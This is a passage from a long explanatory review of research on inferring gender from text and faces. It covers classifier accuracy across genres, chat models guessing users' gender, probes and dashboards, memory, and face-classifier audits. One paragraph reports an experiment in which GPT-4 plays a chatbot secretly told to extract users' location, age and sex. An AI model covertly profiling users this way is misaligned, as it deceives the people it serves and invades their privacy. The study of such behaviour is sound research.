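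This comparison is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. The guesses depended only on the tweets, so even an ideal guesser's answers would track the tweets more closely than gender does. The researchers found better evidence by training two programs on the same users' tweets, one using the majority guesses and the other using the users' stated gender. On new users, the first was right 83.4% of the time and the second 85.3%, and the first mislabeled noticeably more men as women. A program that learns from people's guesses about text therefore picks up some of their errors.

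People have some sense of when they are guessing badly. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average confidence was 3.47 when they were right and 2.84 when they were wrong. In an earlier experiment (Flekova, Giorgi and colleagues, 2015, *Analyzing crowdsourced assessment of user traits through Twitter posts*), women guessed slightly more accurately than men, at about 75% versus 73%. The women were also more confident, including when they were wrong.

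### Unfamiliar text

If a program has learned which genres and topics go with each gender in one collection, it should do worse on another. A Dutch contest in 2019 tested this with tweets, YouTube comments and news articles. Teams trained programs on two of the genres and tested them on the third, and also trained and tested programs within each genre. *ABI Neural Ensemble Model for Gender Prediction* (Vanmassenhove, Moryossef and colleagues, 2019) describes the winning entry, a weighted vote among 25 neural networks. Its accuracy averaged 64.9% within a genre and 56.3% across genres, where guessing would score about 50%. *Overview of the CLIN29 Shared Task on Cross-Genre Gender Prediction in Dutch* (Haagsma, Kreutz and colleagues) reports that the eight teams' programs lost the most accuracy on news when tested across genres.

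Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in English. They trained programs on the blogs and tested them on the online conversations from the 2013 PAN task, then did the reverse. RoBERTa, the best of the transformers they fine-tuned, lost about ten points of accuracy in each direction. Logistic regression's accuracy fell from 76% to 57% on blogs and from 60% to 51% on conversations.

| Test | Trained on the same kind of text | Trained on other kinds |
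|---|---|---|
| Dutch tweets (Vanmassenhove and colleagues) | 65.0% | 55.9% |
| Dutch YouTube comments (Vanmassenhove and colleagues) | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Dutch news (Vanmassenhove and colleagues) | 66.3% | 55.8% |
| English blogs, RoBERTa (Chen and colleagues) | 79% | 69% |
| English conversations, RoBERTa (Chen and colleagues) | 64% | 55% |

The drop is sometimes smaller. Vanmassenhove and colleagues cite the 2016 PAN task, in which the best programs trained on tweets and tested on other social media text scored 76% for English and 73% for Spanish, but only 62% for Dutch. The test text was probably closer to tweets than news articles are.

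Chen and colleagues also found that the same features of style often didn't go with the same gender in different datasets. In the PAN conversations, women used more adjectives in English, but men used more in Spanish. Long words and complex sentences were related to gender in the blogs but not in the English conversations. RoBERTa often mislabeled men as women when they wrote about shoes, handbags or furniture, and women as men when they wrote about games.

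Malvina Nissim, who helped organize the Dutch contest, has argued that what makes these programs accurate on familiar text also makes them fail on new text. A word like "handbag" can be a useful cue in one collection but cause errors in another.

### Taking out the words

One response is to remove the words. Van der Goot, Nissim and colleagues "bleached" tweets by replacing each word with a description of its form, which hid what the tweet was about. For "Doritos", the program received the word's length (seven characters), its pattern of consonants and vowels, its initial capital, and its frequency in the training data. Bleaching kept the positions of punctuation marks and emojis.

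The researchers compared bleached text with ordinary words for predicting gender in English, Dutch, French, Portuguese and Spanish, using 200 tweets per user and equal numbers of women and men. When programs were trained and tested on the same language, accuracy averaged 80.5% with words and 68.7% with bleached text. When they were trained on four languages and tested on the fifth, accuracy fell to 56.3% with words and 63.9% with bleached text. Emojis were among the features that most consistently pointed to women, and quotation marks and question marks were among those that pointed to men.

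So some evidence of gender remains when the words are removed, and it carries over to other languages better than the words do. But a new language is an unusually hard test for a word-based program, because most of the words it has learned are useless there. Even so, the word-based program did better than the bleached one on Portuguese, which shares many words with Spanish. The bleached program also needed a lot of text. Given 20 Dutch tweets per user instead of 200, it was right 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

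People can also use some of this evidence. French speakers who knew no Dutch guessed the gender of Dutch users from 20 tweets with 60.3% accuracy, and Dutch speakers were 58.7% accurate on Portuguese tweets.

The cues that remain after bleaching are still habits of a particular time and place. Huffaker and Calvert (2005), in *Gender, Identity and Language Use in Teenage Blogs*, found that boys used emoticons more than girls did. A program that had learned from Twitter to treat such symbols as signs of a female writer would have been wrong about many of these boys.

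The newest results are somewhat more favorable to gender classifiers. Meier and colleagues reported in 2026 that RoBERTa, fine-tuned on data from the 2014 PAN task, correctly classified 68% of users in the 2017 data, which they call striking for such a change of domain. But the 2014 data included tweets and the 2017 data was all tweets, so the change may have been smaller than the one from tweets to news. When Meier and colleagues hid all the nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs from their transformers, accuracy on the 2017 data fell only slightly, which suggests that the transformers were using more than topic.

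A wider range of training text may also help. *When Writing Style Drifts* (2026) covers a related task, deciding whether two texts have the same author. Programs trained on one genre did much worse on others, but a language model trained on a mixture of genres held up best. Gender classifiers might also benefit from such a mixture, though it would probably do little for someone like the 16-year-old boy, whose use of hearts is more typical of girls.

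## What chat models infer about their users

A chat model can guess a writer's gender from a pasted text without any training for the task, but published results on how well this works seem to contradict each other. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly identified the sex of Reddit users 97.8% of the time. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025) reports that the newer GPT-4o answered "uncertain" for about 92% of student essays.

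The results conflict mostly because the tests measure different things. Some measure whether a model can find clues to gender in text that contains them, and others measure whether it will guess when there are none. In a few, researchers look inside the model for an estimate of the user's gender and check whether its answers depend on that estimate.

### Finding clues in Reddit histories

Staab and colleagues gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users, posted between 2012 and early 2016, and asked for eight traits, including sex, age and location. The researchers had no record of the users' actual traits, so they read the comments and labeled the users by hand. For sex, they could enter "male" or "female" or leave the field blank. They also rated their certainty and how hard the trait was to infer.

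This procedure left out most of the difficult cases. The researchers entered a sex for 311 of the 520 users, and tested the models on the 279 they were at least "quite certain" about. They had rated 226 of those 279 as easy, meaning that the user stated the trait outright or a reader could work it out without much deduction. Their guidelines give a comment that begins "My wife and I" as an example of an easy deduction. A labeler who took such a comment as evidence of a man would have made the same assumption as Gemini did about the writer who was marrying Kelsey, and GPT-4 would have been marked correct if it agreed.

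A few clues were harder to interpret. In one example, which the researchers wrote to resemble a real comment, the user finished school in Switzerland and then had to do an "obligatory RS" before university. RS is recruit school, the start of the military service that Switzerland requires only of men.

GPT-4's 97.8% accuracy applies only to the 54% of users whose sex attentive readers thought they could tell. The result is still strong because the readers could see which forums the comments came from, such as r/AskWomen or r/beards, and GPT-4 couldn't.

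GPT-4 made more mistakes when it had to label everyone. Staab and colleagues also gave it 100 tweets from each of 1,900 people in the English part of the 2018 PAN data, and it labeled 90.2% of the people correctly. The best program in the 2018 contest had reached 82.2% on other people from the same collection, so the error rate of GPT-4, a general chat model with no training on the task, was a little over half that of the program.

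In conversation, GPT-4 did much worse. The researchers had one copy of GPT-4 play a chatbot secretly told to find out where the user lived, their age and their sex, while another copy played users trying not to reveal these details. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guess about sex was right 67.9% of the time. Real users may reveal more, since most aren't trying to hide this information.

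In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) repeated the Reddit test under stricter conditions, using the histories of 208 real users averaging about 450 comments each. They took their labels from the flairs users had attached to their own names and filtered out direct disclosures of the traits. With the method of Staab and colleagues, GPT-4o still identified the right sex for 93.8% of users. GraphProfiler itself first turns a history into a network of linked facts, recording which post each fact came from. It was somewhat less accurate, at 88.5%, but its inferences could be traced to particular posts.

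That evidence was concentrated in very few posts. For sex, GraphProfiler typically cited about 3% of a user's history. When the researchers showed GPT-4o only the cited posts, it recovered the user's age or sex 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of posts chosen at random. A long history therefore helps mainly by giving a model hundreds of chances to find a revealing remark.

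### Essays with few clues

School essays give a model far fewer chances to infer the writer's gender. Yang and colleagues used 5,592 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12 and told GPT-4o to label each writer "Male", "Female" or "Uncertain". They ran each essay five times with reworded instructions and took the majority answer.

| Essay topic | Essays | Share given a gender | Accuracy on those |
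|---|---|---|---|
| Summer projects | 875 | 6.4% | 94.7% |
| Mandatory extracurricular activities | 839 | 13.5% | 96.1% |
| Cell phones at school | 813 | 4.4% | 85.7% |
| Grades for extracurricular activities | 807 | 9.5% | 90.0% |
| Community service | 760 | 6.2% | 93.1% |
| Distance learning | 1,498 | 7.8% | 92.4% |

Averaged over the topics, GPT-4o named a gender for 8% of the essays and was right in 92% of those cases, so it correctly identified the gender of only about 7% of all students. It named a gender most often for essays on mandatory extracurricular activities, perhaps because students mentioned their own sports and clubs.

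These results fit the Reddit results quite well. In both cases the model was right more than nine times out of ten when the text contained a clue, and the main difference was how often it did. Staab and colleagues removed users without clues before calculating accuracy, while Yang and colleagues let GPT-4o set such students aside.

A lack of clues may not fully explain GPT-4o's caution about gender, though. When the researchers asked whether each student was a native speaker of English, GPT-4o gave a definite answer for at least 97% of the essays on every topic. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that a first language leaves clearer traces in writing than gender does. But on five of the six topics, GPT-4o would have been more accurate if it had answered "native" every time. It apparently guessed more readily about language than about gender, regardless of the evidence.

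GPT-4o also graded the essays, in separate sessions. Its grades showed little gender bias, whether or not it had identified the student's gender.

### Guessing from neutral questions

Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, tested what models infer about users from questions that contain no explicit sign of who is asking. They collected 212 everyday questions of this kind, such as "How do I improve my credit score?", and gave them to 18 models with instructions to look for clues about the person and then choose between "Male" and "Female". The models also had to choose a race, income level, type of location and level of education, and give a reason for each choice. The instructions didn't offer "unknown" as an option, but a model could still answer that way.

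The main measure is the response rate:

response rate = R / Q

Q is the number of questions, and R is the number for which the model names a gender. This is the same calculation as coverage, but here a lower figure is better because Panda and colleagues consider abstention the only correct answer. They also calculate separate rates for "male" and "female", which add up to the total.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini named a gender for at least 210 of the 212 questions (about 99%), answering "male" for 157 and "female" for 53. xAI's Grok-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku also guessed almost every time, but OpenAI's GPT-5 abstained on nearly every question. Larger models did not consistently abstain more than smaller ones, which suggests that the difference comes from how companies train their models rather than from size.

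Most models that guessed a gender answered "male" more often than "female". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, with 82 "female" answers and 57 "male". The models' reasons followed familiar stereotypes. They tended to read technical or analytical wording as male, and questions about care, teaching or hospitality as female. One model attributed a question about going on a cruise to a woman because the person was planning ahead. Models often gave little or no reason for answering "male", as if it were the default. Some called their own reasoning speculative but still named a gender.

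Nobody recorded who wrote the questions, so the accuracy of these guesses can't be measured. Panda and colleagues told the models to infer a gender, so the response rate measures how often a model guesses when asked, not how often it assumes a gender when a user asks about credit scores. A model can therefore get a bad score just by following instructions. GPT-5's result is more informative because it abstained even though the instructions told it to choose.

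In a second version of the experiment, Panda and colleagues told the models not to rely on stereotypes, generalizations or vague language, and to answer "Unknown" if there were no clear clues. Guesses about gender and race almost disappeared, even from models that had guessed nearly every time, but the models still made some guesses about education. Because the researchers added the warning and the "Unknown" option together, it's unclear which had more effect. All of the questions were neutral, so the experiment also can't show whether a model with these instructions would still use a real clue. The essay results suggest that it might, since GPT-4o had an "uncertain" option there and was usually right when it didn't choose it.

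Panda and colleagues also looked for signs that models guess a user's gender without being told to. They had three models answer each question normally, then as if a man had asked, then as if a woman had. The normal answer was slightly closer in meaning to the version for the gender the model had guessed. For the questions that GPT-4.1 Mini attributed to men, the average distance was 0.93 from the "male" version and 0.96 from the "female" one. Such small differences could come from the topic. A question about looking after a patient might lead a model both to guess "female" and to write a warm answer, even if the model hadn't assumed anything about the user when answering.

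### Newer models and misplaced confidence

Newer models still differ widely when they have to choose. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested six models in July 2026 on three handwritten exam answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The writers were a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The models had to match each answer to one of these descriptions and say how confident they were. The answers run against stereotype, since the boy wrote the most formal one and the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets.

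| Model | Correct matches (chance is 33%) | Average stated confidence | Times the boy's answer went to the woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 3 of 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 2 of 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 22 of 42 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 25 of 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 25 of 42 |

Three texts on one topic can't show how accurate these models are in general. The descriptions also combined age with gender, so a model that attributed the boy's answer to the woman may have misjudged only his age. The results on confidence are more useful. The two least accurate models were about as confident as Gemini 3.1 Pro and much more confident than Claude Fable 5. For five of the six models, higher confidence didn't go with more correct answers, and in some cases it went with fewer. A system that addressed users as men or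 women only when the model reported high confidence could therefore still misgender many of them.

### Linear probes

A model might also keep an estimate of the user's gender without stating it. Researchers look for such estimates with linear probes. As a model processes a text, each of its layers represents every word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called activations (5,120 numbers in Meta's Llama 2 Chat 13B). A probe applies the logistic regression formula from earlier to these numbers instead of word counts, with one weight for each number, and gives the probability that the user is, say, a woman.

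Researchers run conversations by users of known gender through the model and train a probe to predict that gender from the model's activations, leaving the model unchanged. They then test the probe on other conversations. If it does much better than a baseline, the activations contain information about the user's gender.

Finding information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it when it answers. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing either, since it might be there in a form that a weighted sum can't pick up.

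Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on Llama 2 Chat 13B. They couldn't find enough real conversations with labeled users, so they had language models write 2,400 conversations, each with a male or a female user. After the last user message, they added the words "I think the gender of this user is" and read the activations at that point. The gender probe was right for 94% of the 480 conversations not used in training.

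The added words made little difference on these conversations, although they could have prompted Llama to make an inference it wouldn't otherwise have made. A second probe, which read the activations at the end of the user's own message, was right 91% of the time.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether Llama used the information. While it was writing an answer, they shifted its activations toward "male" or "female":

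x′ = x + N·v

In this formula, x is the original list of activations, v is the direction given by the second probe's weights, and N is the strength of the shift, which they set to 8. They shifted the activations for 30 questions whose answers might depend on gender, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 then compared each pair of answers and could tell the "male" one from the "female" one for 93% of the questions, so changing the internal estimate can change what the model writes.

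### The user-model dashboard

Chen and colleagues used the probes to build a dashboard called TalkTuner. While the user chats, it shows the model's estimates of their gender, age, education and socioeconomic status, each with a percentage. The user can correct an estimate by "pinning" it, which shifts the activations as in the experiment. The researchers planned to include a non-binary category but dropped it because the generated conversations and the resulting probes didn't distinguish being non-binary from sexual orientation. The dashboard has separate readings for "male" and "female", and both can be low, but it can't show that a user is non-binary.

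Nineteen people, 11 women and 8 men, asked the system for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Its estimates of age, gender and education became more accurate as the conversations went on, reaching an average of 78% after six turns. Over all turns, the estimates were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%), though with so few participants the gap could be partly chance. The researchers give no separate accuracy figures for gender.

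One male participant who asked about an outfit kept getting suggestions for dresses. He hadn't stated his gender, and the dashboard showed that Llama had classified him as a woman. The probe's reading was wrong about his gender but matched how the model was treating him. Three participants noticed that they got more detailed answers when they set the gender to male. Another participant, a woman, also got better answers with that setting, and said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer didn't match her own profile.

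### Real conversations

The conversations that Chen and colleagues used for training contained unusually strong clues to the user's gender. The writing instructions required each conversation to reflect that gender, and GPT-4 identified the intended gender in 93% of cases. The probe's 94% is therefore more like the Reddit result than a measure of what a model infers about a typical user.

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations between real people and chatbots, along with traits the people had reported themselves. One collection, PRISM, has 8,011 conversations by 1,500 participants from 75 countries. The researchers gave these to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and told it to pick one answer for each of seven traits. It refused to do this for about 500 conversations, mostly on controversial subjects.

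On gender, Kimi scored 58.6 on a type of F1 that equals accuracy when every conversation gets exactly one label. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 49.8, and guessing randomly among the three gender options would have scored 33.3. Kimi answered "male" too often. Even so, gender and English proficiency were the only traits on which it did better than always giving the most common answer.

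Kimi had to choose a gender for every conversation it didn't refuse. With an "uncertain" option, it might have answered rarely and accurately, as GPT-4o did on the essays. To save on computing costs, the researchers also turned off the models' ability to reason before answering, so Kimi may be able to do better than it did in this test.

The probes that Neplenbroek and colleagues trained on two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, were also weak. In the later layers, most probes beat the baselines, so the activations contained some information about users. But even in the easiest version of the test, with two equally common groups, the best probes scored only about 70, where guessing would score about 50. They predicted English proficiency better than any other trait, including gender.

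### What changes the advice

Neplenbroek and colleagues also checked how much a user's traits affect the advice they get. They took real conversations and added a new question at the end, such as what starting salary to ask for in a particular job. Each conversation got the same 50 questions in each of five areas: salary, government benefits, medicine, law and politics. Llama, Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B answered them.

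In PRISM, all three models recommended salaries that differed by the user's gender. The differences were statistically significant but only on the order of $100 a year, while recommendations could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations. In the other four areas, no two groups, on any trait, got different answers to more than about two of the 50 questions.

The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice much better than the user's traits did. For instance, Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel, and lower ones after conversations about tight budgets or looking for a job. To compare the influence of topic and group directly, the researchers looked at pairs of users and averaged over all the traits in PRISM. This table shows how far apart Gemma's salary recommendations were for the two users in a pair.

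| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

A difference in topic added $173 to $194 to the gap, and a difference in group added only $4 to $25.

This doesn't make the advice fair, because people choose their own topics, and those choices often vary by group. In PRISM, younger users talked about job searches more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. Gender could work the same way if women and men bring different subjects to a chatbot, as they did to their blogs. A woman could then get worse advice than a man even if the model never inferred that she was a woman, and correcting its estimate of her gender wouldn't help. Telling the models not to base their advice on user characteristics worked only for the political questions.

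The small effect of gender can be reconciled with the dashboard study, in which participants saw answers change when they switched the gender setting. Fixing that setting pushes the model's estimate to one extreme, while in an ordinary conversation the estimate is usually weak. Experiments that change a user's wording or add stereotypical cues fall between these two cases, because they supply clues that many real conversations lack.

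PRISM doesn't perfectly represent ordinary use. Its creators paid the participants and, in over half of the conversations, told them to discuss their values or something controversial. Neplenbroek and colleagues also added their advice questions to unrelated conversations. A person who has just spent an hour discussing their career with a chatbot may have given it much more information to base inferences on.

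### What memory adds

Many chatbots now keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. This puts them in a position more like the one in the Reddit tests, with a long history to draw on. Suppose that each conversation has an 8% chance of containing a clear clue to gender, which is how often GPT-4o named a gender for the essays. If the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one clue in n conversations is

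1 − 0.92ⁿ

or 57% after 10 conversations and 92% after 30. Real conversations aren't independent. Someone who is pregnant may mention it every week, while someone who only asks for help with code may never give a clue. But a model that learns little from one conversation could still learn the gender of many of its regular users.

Memory can also preserve mistakes. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users, then set tasks such as writing a dating profile for the user or describing their apartment. Another model judged that between 35% and 49% of each model's claims about the users did not follow from the facts. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because tasks like describing an apartment required the models to make things up. The rates also cover all kinds of claims, not just those about gender.

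In a small follow-up with two invented users, the models kept a written profile over eight rounds of conversation. Nine of the 12 models steadily added about 5 to 15 guesses per round, and the five that added them fastest removed no more than 5% of their earlier guesses. Sun and colleagues had told the models to preserve existing profile content, which probably made the buildup worse. Still, the results show how a wrong gender, guessed from a single remark, could stay in a profile for a long time. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that models also overgeneralize from limited evidence in real conversations, and warns against treating inferred traits as reliable memories unless someone has verified them.

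Even a correct memory can cause problems. *HUSH-Bench* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle sensitive history, includes a user who asks for a quiet Saturday plan to help them "feel like myself again". Earlier conversations mention painting, biking, and the user's gender transition. Remembering the transition might keep a chatbot from misgendering this user, but they may not want the chatbot to mention it when they are only planning a Saturday.

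It is less clear how a guessed gender affects users over weeks or months. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people who used personalized chatbots over time, but the researchers gave the models summaries of earlier conversations or survey-based descriptions and told them not to speculate beyond these.

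## Error rates across groups in face classifiers

Most of the accuracy figures so far combine everyone tested. Researchers studying face classifiers began reporting errors separately for each group early on, and later audits of other systems followed their example.

A face classifier finds the face in an image and crops the image around it. A neural network then turns the pixels into a list of numbers. As in a text classifier, a weighted sum of these numbers determines whether the program outputs "male" or "female". Developers train the network on faces labeled by gender. If few of those faces belong to dark-skinned women, mistakes on them have little effect on training.

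### Gender Shades

These programs were already known to be less accurate on women's faces. In 2015, NIST, the US standards institute, tested classifiers from five companies and a university on nearly a million visa photos and mugshots, and found that accuracy was 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points lower for women than for men. NIST used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean.

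In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) looked at gender and skin type together. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist placed each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale of skin types that doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. The researchers called the first three types "lighter" and the last three "darker". They took gender from names, titles such as "Ms" and the photographs, so their labels record perceived gender.

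In April and May 2017, they ran the portraits through commercial classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table shows the share of each group that the classifiers mislabeled.

| Group | Share of portraits | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
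| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the portraits but at least 61% of each classifier's errors. Looking at gender or skin color alone would have understated the problem for this group. IBM's classifier mislabeled 20.3% of all women and 22.4% of all darker-skinned people, but more than a third of darker-skinned women.

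The makeup of a test set can hide such a gap. IBM's overall error rate is the average of its four group rates, weighted by each group's share of the portraits:

0.213 × 34.7% + 0.250 × 12.0% + 0.233 × 7.1% + 0.303 × 0.3% = 12.1%

An existing US government test set, IJB-A, was 59.4% lighter-skinned men and only 4.4% darker-skinned women. With those proportions and the same error rates for the four groups, IBM's overall error rate would have fallen to 5.1%.

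The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have explained part of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore examined South Africa separately, because its parliament had consistently good portraits of both lighter- and darker-skinned members. Microsoft's classifier made no errors on the men or the lighter-skinned women in this group, but mislabeled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women. The comparison is small, with only about 27 lighter-skinned women, but it suggests photo quality wasn't the main cause.

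### What the companies fixed

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added classifiers from Amazon and Kairos. All three companies in the original audit had released new versions within seven months of it. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
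| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

Microsoft and Face++ nearly closed the gap in error rates between groups, so the gap wasn't an unavoidable limit of the technology. The results also suggest that naming companies in public pushes them to fix their products, though nobody knows how well Amazon's and Kairos's classifiers did in 2017. A classifier that does well on formal portraits of politicians may still do badly on ordinary snapshots.

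Amazon disputed the findings about its service, Rekognition. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, a general manager at Amazon Web Services, objected that the researchers had used a version from before a major update in November 2018. Amazon had tested the new version on more than 12,000 images of women and men from six ethnic groups and found no significant differences in accuracy, but Wood's post gives no accuracy figure for any group. Ethnicity is also a rough substitute for skin type, because skin color varies widely within ethnic groups.

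Wood also objected to how the audit handled confidence scores, as did *Note to Press* (2019) from ITIF, a technology policy think tank. Amazon advised its customers to rely on a gender label only at 99% confidence or more if a mistake could hurt someone, while the audit counted every label. The threshold makes a large difference to the error rate. When IBM repeated the test on its updated classifier and counted only answers above 99% confidence, the error rate for darker-skinned women was 3.5%, compared with the 17.0% that Raji and Buolamwini found.

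A confidence threshold reduces coverage as well as errors, because it withholds a label from any face that scores below it. In the 2017 test, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A strict threshold would have left many more of those women without a label. A developer who ignored the scores would have received a label for every face, but some of those labels would have been wrong.

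Both critics also stressed the difference between facial analysis, which estimates traits such as gender, and facial recognition, which matches a face to a particular person. ITIF accused the press of confusing the two, while Wood accused the researchers of using facial analysis to judge facial recognition. They were right that the two differ. A 31% error rate for gender doesn't mean that Rekognition would mistake 31% of darker-skinned women for somebody else. But the audit did test the feature that is relevant to gender inference.

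A group of AI researchers defended the audit in an open letter. According to VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis*, they also criticized Amazon's use of only two gender labels, a problem neither audit had measured.

### Transgender men and women

In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) used labels that people had chosen for themselves. They collected 2,450 public Instagram photos, 350 for each of seven hashtags: #man, #woman, #transman, #transwoman, #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender. Each photo had to show a single, clear face that was at least three-quarters visible. The researchers counted "male" as correct for #man and #transman, and "female" as correct for #woman and #transwoman.

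| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| #man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% |

On average, the services mislabeled 2.4% of the #man photos and 29.5% of the #transman photos. Amazon's service labeled 134 of the 350 #transman photos "female". One photo showed a shirtless trans man with surgery scars on his chest, which many people would recognize as a sign that he was trans. Amazon's service classified him as female, and the other three classified him as male.

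Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that the training photos showed a narrower range of men than of women, and that the services therefore learned a stricter pattern for "male". They couldn't check this. The services also gave conflicting results, even for cisgender people. University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019) reports that two systems gave different answers for Scheuerman, who is a man.

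A hashtag is better evidence of gender identity than an annotator's impression, but the hashtag groups overlap, because trans men may also post under #man and some people who use #transman are non-binary. People who tag a photo #transman might also be earlier in their transition than trans men who don't, in which case the error rate for trans men in general would be lower than the one measured. The researchers didn't break down the results by skin type, so the study doesn't show whether error rates were even higher for darker-skinned trans people.

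### Why two labels guarantee errors

For the three other hashtags, Scheuerman and colleagues set the accuracy at 0% without counting results, because neither "male" nor "female" is right for a non-binary person. More or better training data can't raise that figure, because it can only change which of the two wrong labels a binary classifier gives.

A binary classifier misgenders every non-binary person, so if a share q of the people in a test are non-binary, its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − q. With q at 1%, a company could still truthfully advertise 99% accuracy for such a classifier.

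A label that describes only appearance can still lead an app to misgender someone. Clarifai called its feature "gender appearance" and used the labels "masculine" and "feminine". If most observers agree that a particular non-binary person looks feminine, the label "feminine" is correct as an estimate of perceived gender, but an app that uses it to greet the person as "ma'am" misgenders them. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) treats gender as a matter of self-identification, and on that view observers' agreement about a face doesn't determine the person's gender.

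A confidence threshold prevents these errors only when the classifier's confidence score is low. Non-binary people don't all look ambiguous, and a classifier may give a very high score to a face with heavy eye makeup or a beard. In the Instagram study, one person had written in capital letters that they were non-binary and that nobody should call them "she", but every service that classified gender labeled the photo "female".

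Adding a "nonbinary" label makes it possible to classify nonbinary people correctly, but gender identity still isn't visible in an image. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) used the vision-language model InternVL2-8B to label people in AI-generated images as "female", "male", "nonbinary" or "unclear". The model chose "nonbinary" for 332 of about 5.7 million people, or one in 17,000. These people don't exist, so they have no gender identity to check the labels against, but the result does show that a model may rarely use a label even when it is available. The model didn't use "unclear" as a substitute for "nonbinary" either. In a sample of images where it found nobody with a recognizable gender, the usual reasons were that people were blurred, hidden or very small.

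### Audits from 2025 and 2026

The 2017 and 2018 tests don't show how today's products perform. Microsoft has since removed gender classification from its face service, and IBM has withdrawn its face service, so nobody can repeat the original audit in full. Newer tests cover other programs, including general-purpose models that can describe a photo.

In these tests, the gap between women and men is usually small. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, Elobaid (2026) tested four models on images from two video collections. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly classified 94.2% of women and 99.2% of men on the first collection, and 98.3% of women and 96.7% of men on the second. With 120 images per group, a five-point difference is only six images. Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal was over 93% accurate for both genders on the first collection, but on the second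 it correctly classified only 55.0% of women and 42.5% of men.

*Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) used about 2,000 faces from FairFace, a collection labeled by seven racial groups and two genders. Three ordinary vision-language models, which write their answers one word at a time, had gender gaps of 1.0 to 3.2 points, and the models didn't all favor the same gender. The gaps were larger and less stable in diffusion models, which refine many words at once.

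In the 2017 audit, the gap between women and men ranged from 8.1 to 20.6 points. It has clearly narrowed in most of these newer tests, though they used different photographs. Progress on the worst gap in *Gender Shades* is harder to judge because Elobaid measured accuracy by gender and by skin tone separately, so the average for all women could still hide low accuracy for darker-skinned women. The best direct evidence that vendors reduced that gap is still the 2018 follow-up. The newer tests also don't measure accuracy for transgender people, so they can't show whether the large gaps in the Instagram study have narrowed.

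Face classifiers can do badly on some groups even when their overall accuracy is good. In *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*, Rondina, Vinci and colleagues (2025) tested the Amazon and Clarifai services on 400 photos, half of them of people with Down syndrome. Both services correctly identified 85% of the men and boys with Down syndrome as male, compared with 94% of other men and boys for Amazon and 97% for Clarifai. The paper dates from a 2023 conference, so both services may have changed since. Age may explain part of the gap, because all the misclassified males with Down syndrome were children or teenagers.

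The same study tested Amazon's recommended confidence threshold of 99%. At that threshold, Rekognition correctly labeled only 66% of males with Down syndrome, compared with 90% of other males. About 5% of its labels for males with Down syndrome were wrong but still met the threshold. The threshold removed most of the errors, but it left males with Down syndrome without a label much more often than other males.

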